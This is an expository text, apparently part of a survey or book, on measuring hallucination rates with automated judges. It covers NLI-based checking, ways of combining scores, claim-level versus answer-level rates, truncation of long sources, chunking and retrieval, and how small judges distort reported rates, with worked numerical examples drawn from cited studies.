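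For the MultiNLI model, going from full texts to two-sentence blocks raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 73.5%. For the model also trained on VitaminC, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 74.7%, and most of that gain came from the trained version. With the simple version, this model did best when it was given the full document and only the summary was split. The two models also have different architectures, so VitaminC may not be the only reason for the difference. Splitting the source seems to help mainly judges that were trained on sentence pairs and can't handle longer text.

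It also has a drawback, which Kryściński and colleagues pointed out. The library notice mentions a renovation in its first sentence and says in its second that the council "paid most of the £2.1 million cost". The claim "The renovation cost £2.1 million" needs both sentences, so a judge that sees one at a time may flag it. This happened less often than one might expect. On Kryściński and colleagues' test set, the trained version of SummaC reached 89.5%, against 75.9% for FactCC. But as they noted, the summarisers of the time mostly paraphrased single sentences. A text that combines facts from several pages would have more of its claims wrongly flagged.

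Whether splitting claims helps also depends on how they are paired with evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the evidence for each. A language model was better at judging the rumours when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every smaller claim, splitting did not improve the judgements and often made them worse. Akhter and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting helps.

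In their experiment people chose the evidence, whereas an ordinary pipeline has to find it automatically. *HalluScan* pairs each claim with the passage that is most similar to it in meaning. If that turns out to be the wrong passage, the judge flags a supported claim. HallDetect avoids choosing a passage in advance by comparing every claim with pieces of several sizes, from the whole source down to a sixteenth of it. (A source longer than the judge's context window makes all of this harder.)

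### Turning scores into a verdict

The three column maxima in the SummaC example have to become a verdict on the summary. There are several ways to combine them, and with a threshold of 0.5 they disagree:

| Rule | Score | Verdict on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | Supported |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.34 | Unsupported |
| Minimum | 0.04 | Unsupported |

The two good sentences offset the bad one in the mean, and the problem gets worse as the text gets longer. With nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the mean is 0.89. The minimum is still 0.04, the score of the unsupported sentence, however many good sentences surround it.

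Taking the mean can work better than taking the minimum. When Laban and colleagues compared the rules on their six datasets, the mean of the column maxima reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the minimum only 68.8%. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, checked the grammatical links between the words of a sentence one by one. By their definition, a single unsupported link makes the sentence non-factual, yet they found the minimum "very unstable" and used the mean. Under the minimum, one mistaken low score is enough to mark a text as unsupported, and such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of scores grows.

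The mean also did better in these tests than the 0.5 threshold would suggest, because Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset. A threshold of 0.7 would have caught the bad summary in the table. Without labelled examples, people tend to use 0.5, as HallDetect and MiniCheck do, but a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on contracts as on news. Raising the threshold for "supported" can only increase the reported rate, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

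To measure a rate, it is usually simpler to apply the threshold to each claim and count the verdicts than to average the scores. In the SummaC example, this gives one unsupported sentence out of three.

HallDetect combines scores in a more elaborate way. It cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups of sentences, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks. An NLI model compares the claim with every chunk, and the claim's score is:

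score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

The two probabilities can come from different chunks. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up news story about a city's transit plan, in which the mayor supports the plan, a council member votes against it and nobody mentions parking:

| Claim | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
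| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will feature underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

If any claim scores zero or below, HallDetect flags the whole answer. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores and flags the answer if the result is 0.5 or lower.

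This rule works well for contradictions but is erratic on neutral claims, such as the one about parking. The judge rates most chunks as irrelevant to such a claim, so both probabilities are small and the score is slightly above or below zero. If an answer has nine claims that score 0.9 and one invented claim that scores −0.02, HallDetect flags the answer. If the invented claim scores +0.02 instead, the geometric mean is 0.61 and the answer passes. The verdict depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, much as in the pipeline that ignored the neutral label.

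Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect with its NLI model applied to each whole source and answer. On a set of news summaries, the whole-text check had a recall of 0.517 and a precision of 0.833. HallDetect's recall was between 0.961 and 1.000, depending on which language model split the claims, and its precision was between 0.580 and 0.643. Since the reported rate equals the true rate times recall divided by precision, the whole-text check would report about 0.6 times the true rate, and HallDetect 1.5 to 1.7 times. On summaries of dialogues, one version of HallDetect had a recall of 0.944 and a precision of 0.224, so it would report more than four times the true rate.

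The NLI model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the procedure around it. The comparison changed both how the answer was split and how the source was cut, so it can't show which mattered more. Oukelmoun and colleagues built HallDetect for auditing, where a missed hallucination is worse than a false alarm. The trade-off may be good for that purpose, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a model hallucinates.

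### Counting claims or counting answers

A claim-level rate is the share of claims that are unsupported. An answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim. The two rates can differ considerably for the same system.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both for systems that look up legal texts and answer questions about them. The table gives results for three of the systems on 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. BM25 and E5 are the search methods.

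| System | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| BM25 with Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |

The first two systems have the same error rate per answer, but Mixtral's rate per claim is more than twice as high as GPT-5's. GPT-5 wrote longer answers, so each answer had more chances to contain an error. The answer-level rate is more useful to someone who needs a whole answer to be free of errors, while someone who will check every statement anyway may care more about the claim-level rate.

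An answer-level rate also does not show how many hallucinations each faulty answer contains. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small test of Gemini and ChatGPT on questions about documents, 40% of each model's answers contained at least one hallucination. Gemini's faulty answers averaged four hallucinations each, while ChatGPT's averaged 1.5.

If every claim has the same chance *u* of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability:

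answer-level rate = 1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ

If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A judge that catches 30% of unsupported claims and never flags a supported one will flag 1.5% of all claims, so the measured share of answers with an unsupported claim will be 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%.

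False alarms build up in the same way. The next table adds the weak and strong judges from the earlier example of 1,000 claims, and assumes that their errors are independent too.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported claim-level rate | Reported answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 100% | 5% | 40% |
| Judge with no false alarms | 30% | 100% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Weak judge | 20% | 98% | 2.9% | 25% |
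| Strong judge | 90% | 95% | 9.3% | 62% |

The strong judge overstates the answer-level rate by 22 points. It wrongly flags only 5% of supported claims, but it has ten chances to do so in an answer with ten supported claims, so it will flag 40% of such answers. Specificity that is good enough for single claims can be far too low for long answers when one unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as hallucinated.

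Real errors are not independent. A model that has misread its source tends to make several related mistakes, so errors bunch together in fewer answers than the formula predicts. In Das and colleagues' counts, BM25 with GPT-5 made 51 unsupported claims in 30 of the 149 answers. Had the claims been spread at random, they would have affected about 43 answers. Some of the bunching comes from differences in length, since longer answers have room for more errors. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark that checks whether claims are factual, found at least one false claim in 60.4% of answers, and in those answers about half of the claims were false on average. The formula is useful for seeing how judge errors grow with length, but an evaluator who wants an answer-level rate should count answers directly.

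A claim-level rate can also be pooled or averaged. Pooling divides the total number of unsupported claims by the total number of claims. Averaging, which Hu and colleagues use, takes the mean of each answer's unsupported share, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. If one answer has one unsupported claim out of two and another has one out of eighteen, pooling gives 10% and averaging gives 28%. Das and colleagues' figures appear to be averages. Pooling their counts gives 1.9% for BM25 with GPT-5 and 2.9% for BM25 with Mixtral, a much smaller gap than the one between 1.5% and 3.4%.

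HallDetect instructs its splitter to return at most ten claims per answer. On answers that average 18 claims, this limit would leave many claims unchecked, and an answer could pass because its errors were among them.

### Refusals and empty answers

Some outputs contain nothing to check. The model may decline to answer, return an empty string or say that the source doesn't cover the question. Whether these count in the denominator can change which model looks better. Suppose two models each get 1,000 questions:

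| | Refusals | Answers | Answers with an unsupported claim | Share of answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 400 | 600 | 90 | 15% | 9% |

Model B hallucinates more often when it answers, but has the lower rate if refusals count as clean answers. Counted this way, a model that refused everything would score 0%. The share of answers that contain a hallucination is the better measure of how far to trust an answer, and the refusal rate should appear next to it. The comparison is only fair if both models answered similar questions, because a model that refuses the hard ones is left with an easier set. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered avoids this problem but leaves a smaller sample.

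An answer with no claims has a claim-level rate of zero divided by zero. A script may record that as zero, an error or a missing value, often without anyone noticing. An empty list of claims can also mean that the splitter failed on an ordinary answer. Evaluators should count these failures separately rather than treat them as clean answers.

A refusal can contain a claim too. "The notice does not say who designed the building" is true of the library notice, but no single sentence in the notice entails it, so a judge that looks for a supporting sentence will probably flag it. "The notice does not give the cost" is false, since the notice gives £2.1 million. To check either statement, the judge has to read the whole source. It is best to check statements about what the source leaves out separately from ordinary claims, so that correct refusals don't raise the hallucination rate and mistaken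 ones are caught.

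## When the source is longer than the judge can read

Many of the small classifiers that serve as judges have a context window of 512 tokens, which is less than a page of text. Sources are often far longer. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, clinical trial reports at 20,000 to 50,000 and some regulatory filings above 100,000.

Suppose the notice about the Harbour Street library is the first paragraph of a 4,000-token council report, and the last page names the local firm that designed the building. An evaluator gives a 512-token judge this report and the claim "A local firm designed the building". The claim takes up part of the window, which leaves room for about 490 tokens of the report, or roughly one eighth of it. The software that runs the judge may stop with an error, or it may cut the report to fit. Some tools cut by default,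 and others do so because of a setting that people copy from example code. The software usually keeps the beginning and returns a score that looks like any other, so the evaluator has no sign that the judge's input lacked the page that names the firm.

### Why the same cut can raise or lower the rate

The effect on the hallucination rate depends on what the judge does when it finds no evidence. In an invented example, a model makes 100 claims about the council report, and 10 are unsupported because each conflicts with a passage in it. The passages relevant to the claims are spread evenly through the report. The judge sees only one eighth of the report but makes no mistakes when it sees the relevant passage.

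A strict judge flags any claim whose evidence it cannot see, so it passes only about 11 of the 90 supported claims and flags everything else. A lenient judge flags a claim only if it sees a conflict, so it catches about 1 of the 10 unsupported claims and passes the other 99 of the 100 claims.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims flagged (of 90) | About 79 | 0 |
| Unsupported claims flagged (of 10) | 10 | About 1 |
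| Sensitivity | 100% | 12.5% |
| Specificity | 12.5% | 100% |
| Reported rate | 89% | 1% |

The true rate is 10%. Both judges are also poor tools for comparing systems. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one is 0.125 for each, so the measured gap between two systems is an eighth of the true gap. If a second system had a true rate of 30%, its measured rate would be 91% with the strict judge and 4% with the lenient one.

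The strict judge is correct given the text it receives, because the definition of "supported" recommended earlier counts a claim as unsupported when the text does not settle it. A classifier that passes a claim only when the entailment score is high enough tends to do the same. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) gives a small example of why. Against the premise "I am a dog", its NLI model gave "I am a cat" an entailment score of 0.023 and "You are a cat" a score of 0.022. The score is about the same whether the text contradicts the claim or is unrelated to it, so a claim whose evidence has been cut off looks the same as a hallucination.

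A judge may be lenient because its prompt covers only contradictions, because the verdict rule ignores the neutral label, or because it learned in training to pass anything that doesn't look wrong. Most judges probably fall somewhere between the two. Evidence is also spread unevenly through a source. News stories tend to put the main facts first, so cutting off the end does less harm than it would to a contract, where the clause on ending the agreement may be deep in the file.

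### Truncation in practice

Liu, He and colleagues provide the clearest measurement, which shows the rate going down. They took stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, had a language model write responses about them, and planted hallucinations in half of the responses. The resulting 337 test cases averaged about 17,500 tokens. They compared a detector that reads 8,000 tokens with one that reads 32,000.

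| | 8,000-token detector | 32,000-token detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cases truncated | 95% | 0% |
| Recall on hallucinations | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

(F1 balances precision and recall.)

A judge that flagged every claim it could not find would have had a recall close to 1 on the truncated cases. The 8,000-token detector had a recall of 0.06, so it must have passed nearly everything. Dividing recall by precision gives the reported rate as a multiple of the true one, and precision can be calculated from recall and F1. The multiple is about 1.2 for the 32,000-token detector. For the 8,000-token detector, the published figures are too heavily rounded to give an exact multiple, but it is between a twentieth and a little over a third.

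The detectors differed in more than their windows, because Liu, He and colleagues trained the one with the longer window themselves. That model was slightly worse on short texts, with an F1 of 77% for whole responses against 79% for an 8,000-token detector, so better general ability is unlikely to explain its lead on long texts. The errors were planted and labelled automatically, so they may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make unprompted.

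*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026), a study of hallucination detectors, is one of the few papers that report how much of their data they cut. It limited each source to 1,800 tokens and each answer to 256, then checked what was lost on three benchmarks. On one of them, RAGBench, the limits kept 94.9% of the source text on average, but 23.4% of the cases were partly cut, and the longest source kept only 11.7% of its text. In addition, 72 hallucinated passages fell outside the data that the detectors scored.

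At least some of those 72 passages were probably in the answers, beyond the 256-token limit, where no detector could label them. Such text is left out of the count entirely, like the unverifiable sentences that a claim splitter discards. Bouke did not measure how the cuts changed the results, but names them as a caveat on the RAGBench figures. Other evaluators can easily repeat the audit by counting the tokens in every source and claim before the run and publishing the share of cases that exceed the window. The average share of text kept is less useful, because a few badly cut sources hardly change it.

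Leaving out context to stay within the window can also cause errors. Metropolitansky and Larson had this problem when they checked whether the claims they had extracted followed from the answers. They first gave an NLI model only the sentence that each claim came from. One claim, that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998, came from the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998". The model labeled the claim neutral because nothing in the sentence identifies "it". When they added the question and the surrounding text, the input often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens.

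On a sample of 80 claims, the NLI model's labels differed from the researchers' 32 times when it was given only the sentence and 12 times when it was given the longer text. The added context helped a lot, even though it was sometimes truncated. A prompted GPT-4o, which could fit the full text, differed from the researchers 5 times. But the NLI model also had trouble with claims that drew on several parts of the context, so truncation can't explain all 12 disagreements.

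Even a judge with a large context window may still be unable to read the whole source. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) describes training a judge for podcast scripts generated from documents. Many of the documents were too long for ModernBERT, a recent classifier model that reads up to 8,192 tokens, so the researchers switched to a language model with 8 billion parameters. They still had to cut the documents to fit each complete prompt into 32,768 tokens.

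### Chunks and the highest score

An evaluator can avoid truncation by splitting the source into chunks short enough for the judge to read, having the judge score the claim against each chunk, and keeping the highest score, as in SummaC.

With this rule, an unsupported claim gets a fresh chance to slip through at every chunk. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly finding support in any one chunk, and that these errors are independent. Over *k* chunks, the chance of at least one false entailment is 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

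| Chunks | Approximate source length, in tokens | Chance that an unsupported claim passes | Reported rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 4,000 | 8% | 9.2% |
| 40 | 20,000 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 63% | 3.7% |

(The last column assumes that the judge never flags a supported claim.)

The tested model invents just as much in every row, but it appears to hallucinate less as its sources get longer. This effect alone could make a comparison between a system that summarises news and one that summarises contracts misleading.

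Real errors aren't independent, because a claim that shares names and phrases with one part of the source probably shares them with others. False entailments will therefore cluster on some claims, and the overall chance of one would grow more slowly than in the table. A stricter threshold also helps, but to keep that chance at 1% over 40 chunks, the judge could make a false entailment in only about one chunk in 4,000. A threshold that strict would probably reject many supported claims too. A threshold tuned on short sources therefore can't simply be reused on long ones.

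Averaging the scores fails in the opposite direction. If one chunk out of 40 supports a claim with a score of 0.98 and the others score 0.01, the mean is 0.03, and the judge flags a supported claim. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) tested averaging on summaries of scientific papers, government reports, meetings and news, and most faithful sentences scored close to zero. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, nearly all of those sentences would count as hallucinations.

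### Retrieving a few passages

The judge can read only the few chunks most similar to the claim instead of every chunk. This keeps the input short and leaves fewer chances for a false entailment, but the search can miss the supporting passage. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported and the search finds the evidence for 90% of the rest. It then misses the evidence for 9% of all claims. A strict judge that makes no errors of its own would flag those claims too and report a rate of 19%, almost twice the true rate.

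In *PublicHearingBR*, Fernandes, Dobins and colleagues (2024) used a person as the judge. They had ChatGPT extract the speakers' opinions from 206 transcripts of hearings in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The transcripts averaged about 18,000 words, and the longest had nearly 150,000. To check an opinion, they collected everything the speaker had said, cut it into chunks of five sentences and retrieved the four chunks most similar to the opinion. A consultant from the Chamber then decided whether the opinion could be inferred from those four chunks.

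The consultant found no support in the four chunks for 504 of the 4,238 opinions, or 11.9%. Fernandes and colleagues call these "possible hallucinations" and treat the figure as an upper bound, because the support for some of them may be elsewhere in the transcript. For instance, a speaker may have expressed an opinion only by agreeing with someone else, and the search did not cover other people's speeches. The consultant presumably understood the four chunks, but better judgement could not make up for text the search had missed.

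Fernandes and colleagues then gave the same chunks to four language models, with three versions of the instructions. The basic version asked whether the opinion could be fully inferred from the chunks. The next also asked for the sentences that supported the decision. The last added, among other things, that in case of doubt the model should answer that the opinion could not be inferred. These are the shares of opinions that each model flagged, calculated from the published counts:

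| Judge | Basic instructions | Supporting sentences required | Doubt counts against the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 20.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.1% | 20.6% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.8% | 11.5% | 19.9% |
| Sabiá-3.1 | 7.2% | 8.7% | 9.4% |

The consultant's figure for the same material was 11.9%. GPT-4o with the basic instructions came very close, but only because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. It missed 165 of the 504 opinions the consultant had flagged and wrongly flagged 173 others. With the last version of the instructions, it caught 91% of the 504, but its reported rate was two and a half times the consultant's. How a judge should treat incomplete evidence is partly the evaluator's choice, and here that choice changed the rate by up to 33 percentage points.

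Retrieval can work well even when the judge has a very small context window. *ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial detector built around a model with a 512-token window. The detector splits an answer into claims of at most 60 tokens and drops greetings and other text that states no facts. For each claim, it retrieves as many chunks of the source as fit in the window. An NLI model scores the claim against those chunks, and the final step gives extra weight to low scores. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of model answers with human labels, the detector reached an F1 of 0.83, with a precision of 79.4% and a recall of 87.1%. At those levels, it would overstate the true hallucination rate by only about 10%.

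But that doesn't tell us much about long sources. The longest document in RAGTruth has only 2,632 tokens, according to Liu, He and colleagues, so a handful of chunks covers much of it. Gerner and colleagues say that the small window forces them to retrieve few chunks, which lowers the chance of finding the right ones, and they expect this to matter more with messy real-world data.

One can also retrieve more text around each match. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) did this in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, using six existing scoring methods on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, they found the most similar source sentences, added the neighbouring sentences on both sides, scored the summary sentence against each of these snippets and kept the highest score. Wider snippets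 helped most of the methods, but the amount varied by domain.

They also found that scores were less reliable for claims that resembled large parts of the source. This fits the problem with the highest score, since a claim that resembles everything has many snippets that might wrongly seem to support it. It also makes the right snippet harder to find. A summary's most general sentences, such as a statement of what a judgment decided, are likely to be of this kind. (Much of the study tested whether scores stayed the same when a summary's wording changed but its meaning didn't, so its results are mainly about consistency and not about how often the methods are right.)

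### Facts that have to be combined

Cutting up the source can also separate facts that a claim needs together, like those about the cost of the library's renovation. To show the effect, Yang and Huang scored the claim "Capital of CountryA is CityA" against two facts, first separately and then together:

| Premise | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city | 0.030 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA | 0.117 |
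| Both sentences | 0.632 |

If the two sentences are in different chunks, the highest score is 0.117 and the judge flags the claim. When the judge reads both together, the claim passes at the usual threshold of 0.5. The combined score is understandably not higher, since CityA could be the capital of a province. In a more realistic case, the question asked what position the manager of the football club Tianjin Quanjian had previously held, and the answer was "Captain". One passage identified the manager as Fabio Cannavaro and another described his past as a captain. The answer's highest score against any single passage was 0.115, which rose to 0.842 when the researchers merged the two.

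Summaries often need this kind of combination. Zhang and colleagues used word overlap to estimate which source sentences each summary sentence drew on. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 48% of summary sentences combined more than one source sentence. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences were too far apart to fit in a stretch of five. For government reports, they were spread over 15 sentences or more in 64% of cases. A chunk of five sentences, like those from the Brazilian hearings, would often contain only part of the evidence. These percentages are rough because word overlap is a crude guide to what a sentence relies on.

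Two methods try to gather evidence scattered across the source. InFusE, by Zhang and colleagues, ranks the source sentences by how strongly each supports the claim. It then adds them to the premise one at a time until the judge's probability of "neutral" stops falling, since a sentence that makes the premise more relevant to the claim should lower that probability. InFusE averaged 65.8 across the paper's summarisation tasks, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 63.8 for using only the best single sentence and 62.6 for retrieving a fixed number of sentences. On long chemistry papers, all three scored between 50 and 55, barely above chance.

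Yang and Huang's own method groups chunks before the judge scores them. It converts each chunk into a vector that represents its meaning and links chunks whose vectors are close. It then merges linked chunks into groups of up to 1,024 tokens, starting with the links that connect otherwise separate clusters. An NLI model scores each group, and the final score is the average of these scores, weighted by each group's relevance to the answer.

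To test it, they built a benchmark called HotPotQA-Derived from questions that can be answered only by combining two documents. A language model wrote 72,391 false answers at three levels of difficulty. In the hardest set, each false answer puts together facts that are correct on their own but don't belong together. During the test, each question comes with either its true answer or a false one at random, so guessing scores about 50%. These are results on the hardest set:

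| Judge | Parameters | Alone | With grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 60 million | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 300 million | 54.7% | 78.3% |
| AlignScore-Large | 400 million | 49.9% | 70.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | About 1 billion | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 81.1% | 80.2% |

On their own, the small judges performed at about chance, but they became useful once the method had grouped related passages. The largest, GPT-4o, scored 79.8% without the method and gained nothing from it, presumably because it could already connect the documents itself. The full method also filters out text that states no facts and uses a separate 480-million-parameter model to judge relevance, so the grouping was not solely responsible for the gains. But when Yang and Huang removed only the grouping from the version with HHEM-2.1-Open, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 63.1%.

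Accuracy also depended on chunk size. On the same questions, it rose from 70.1% with chunks of 64 tokens to 78.1% with 128 and 82.7% with 256, then levelled off. Very small chunks break up evidence that the method then has to reassemble.

Accuracy near 50% doesn't show which way a judge errs, because the judge could be flagging every answer or passing every answer. The worked examples suggest that scattered evidence leads to false alarms, but a judge can also pass an answer that combines true facts wrongly if it recognises each fact.

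### Does a longer window help?

These workarounds would all be unnecessary if the judge could read the whole source. That requires a context window large enough to hold the source and a judge that can use what the window contains. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) were early to separate these two requirements, in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*. They suspected that NLI models did badly on summaries because they had learned from premises only about a sentence long. To get training data with longer premises, they turned each question and answer from reading-comprehension tests into a claim about the passage. They trained the same model, RoBERTa, on different datasets and tested it on summary sentences paired with news articles that averaged 546 words.

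| Training data | Average length of premise | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 22 words | 51.9% |
| CosmosQA | 75 words | 56.0% |
| DREAM | 110 words | 75.7% |
| MultiRC | 252 words | 82.0% |
| RACE | 271 words | 86.6% |

Every row used RoBERTa's 512-token window. Articles of this length would often exceed it, so truncation probably lowered scores throughout, but it can't explain a difference of 35 points. The datasets also differ in size and content, and RACE is the largest of the four reading-comprehension sets. DREAM is the smallest, but the model trained on it still did far better than the one trained on CosmosQA. Splitting the article into sentences raised the MultiNLI model's score from 51.9% to 69.9%, still well below what training on longer passages achieved. In a separate comparison by length, the MultiNLI model's accuracy dropped sharply once the premise exceeded about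 150 to 200 words.

Later work has tried to build judges for much longer sources. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) kept a model with a small context window and changed how it combines chunks. The model turns each chunk of the source and of the response into a vector. Another layer, trained for the task, compares all the vectors with one another and produces a single verdict. The verdict can therefore combine information from different chunks, unlike in methods that take the highest of many separate scores.

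They tested it on 950 summaries of book chapters. The chapters in their data averaged 5,101 tokens, and GPT-4o had planted an invented or contradictory sentence in about half of the summaries. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 67.2%. GPT-4o mini, prompted to check the whole summary at once, reached 57.4%, and a method that used GPT-4o mini to split the summary into claims and check each one reached 54.0%. The new model had an advantage, as it had trained on more than 5,000 examples of the same kind. Even so, 67.2% is a modest score for a judge whose verdicts are supposed to add up to a rate. (The paper's precision and recall figures don't fit with its balanced accuracies, so they can't show whether this judge would report too much or too little.)

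The 32,000-token detector from Liu, He and colleagues takes in the whole text at once. They built it by extending a model designed for about 8,000 tokens. They rescaled the numbers that represent each token's position so that the model could handle later positions, then trained it further to fill in missing words in the second half of a text by looking back at the first half.

They also tested how far back the model could use information by hiding a word that it could recover only from an earlier passage. With ordinary training on long texts, accuracy dropped sharply when the passage was more than 1,000 tokens away. With the special training, the model stayed reliable up to about 2,000 tokens but performed poorly from about 4,000. The model therefore could not reliably connect distant points within its 32,000-token window. This may partly explain why the detector still missed 45% of the hallucinations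 in the long documents, even though it truncated none of those documents.

Large language models have a similar weakness. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that models use information less well when it is in the middle of the input than when it is near the beginning or end. A judge's verdict would then depend partly on where the evidence appears in the source.

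Finding the evidence may not be enough either. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on problems with unrelated essays inserted between the evidence and the question. The models' ability to reproduce the evidence fell only slightly until the input reached about 30,000 tokens, but their accuracy at solving the problems fell much more on almost all tasks. These are small models from 2024, the tasks were not claim checking, and newer models may cope better. Still, a judge that can quote the right passage from a long contract may reason about it less well than if it were given the passage alone.

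Chunks are not always the better choice. In Bouke's comparison, the same MiniCheck classifier read each source once whole and once in five chunks, and nearly all the sources fitted within the input limit. It gave a randomly chosen unsupported sentence a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one 83.1% of the time with the whole source and 79.2% of the time with chunks. A plain NLI model did better with chunks on a set of meeting summaries, as expected of a model trained on short premises. An evaluator can test whether a judge handles long sources by running some claims with known evidence twice, once with the full source and once with only the relevant passage. If the verdicts differ, the judge is having trouble with the length of the source rather than with the claim.

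## Judges with few parameters: when nearly everything is called supported

A judge can process the whole source and still pass unsupported claims because it reasons poorly about the text. If it passes nearly all of them, the reported hallucination rate will be close to zero however much the tested model invents. Some small judges do this on a standard benchmark, while others flag almost everything on the same texts.

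### The same 900 summaries, from 2% to 98%

The benchmark, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), contains nearly 18,000 responses that six language models wrote from given documents. Hired annotators marked every hallucinated passage. Two annotators read each response, and they agreed on whether it contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time. A detail that the document did not mention counted as a hallucination even if it might be true. By this standard, about 30% of the news summaries contained at least one hallucination.

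Yang and Huang give precision and recall for 15 judges on the summaries in RAGTruth's test set. The share of hallucinated summaries is lower there than in the whole corpus, and it can be estimated from their table. One judge, HHEM-2.1-Open, has a recall of 98.5% and a precision of 22.7%. If more than about 23% of the summaries contained a hallucination, it would have had to flag more summaries than the test set contains. The test set has 900 summaries, according to *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), and 12 of the 15 recall figures correspond to a whole number of summaries out of 204. The true rate is therefore very probably 204 in 900, or 22.7%.

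Multiplying that rate by a judge's recall and dividing by its precision gives the rate the judge would report. The last column of this table lists the results.

| Judge | Parameters | Precision | Recall | Derived rate (true rate 23%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-Base | 0.2 billion | 68.4% | 6.4% | 2% |
| AlignScore-Large | 0.4 billion | 52.5% | 20.6% | 9% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16% |
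| MiniCheck-FT5 | About 1 billion | 47.2% | 45.1% | 22% |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | Not disclosed | 31.5% | 97.6% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Not disclosed | 23.4% | 89.2% | 86% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.06 billion | 22.7% | 98.5% | 98% |

AlignScore-Base flagged only 19 of the 900 summaries. Thirteen of those contained a hallucination, but it passed the other 191 hallucinated summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open, a small classifier from Vectara, passed only about 15 of the 900. GPT-4-turbo, which is far larger than either, caught nearly every hallucinated summary but also flagged about 430 of the 696 faithful ones.

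MiniCheck-FT5 comes within a point of the true rate because its errors cancel. It flagged 103 faithful summaries and missed 112 hallucinated ones. Someone who used it to find the hallucinated ones would miss more than half. The errors also would not cancel on a different set of texts. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would give a rate of 16% for a model whose true rate was 5%.

A judge that passes nearly everything also hides differences between systems. In the whole corpus, the annotators found hallucinations in 5.7% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 65% of Mistral-7B's. If AlignScore-Base were as sensitive and specific on both models' summaries as it was on the test set, it would report rates of 1.2% and 4.5%.

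A judge with the opposite fault, flagging everything, can still score well on F1. RAGTruth also has models describe a business from structured data, and about 64% of the test responses for that task contained a hallucination. Prompted GPT-4-turbo and a small NLI method called Provenance flagged every response. Both got an F1 of 78.3%, the joint highest among the judges that Yang and Huang class as not specially trained for the task.

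### Why a judge passes unsupported claims

One cause is that judges rely on shared words, as Falke and colleagues suspected in 2019 when NLI models passed the false sentence about Malcolm Fraser's house. An early prompted judge showed the same weakness. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) asked ChatGPT whether summaries were consistent with their articles. On five of six datasets it passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries, but it also passed many inconsistent ones.

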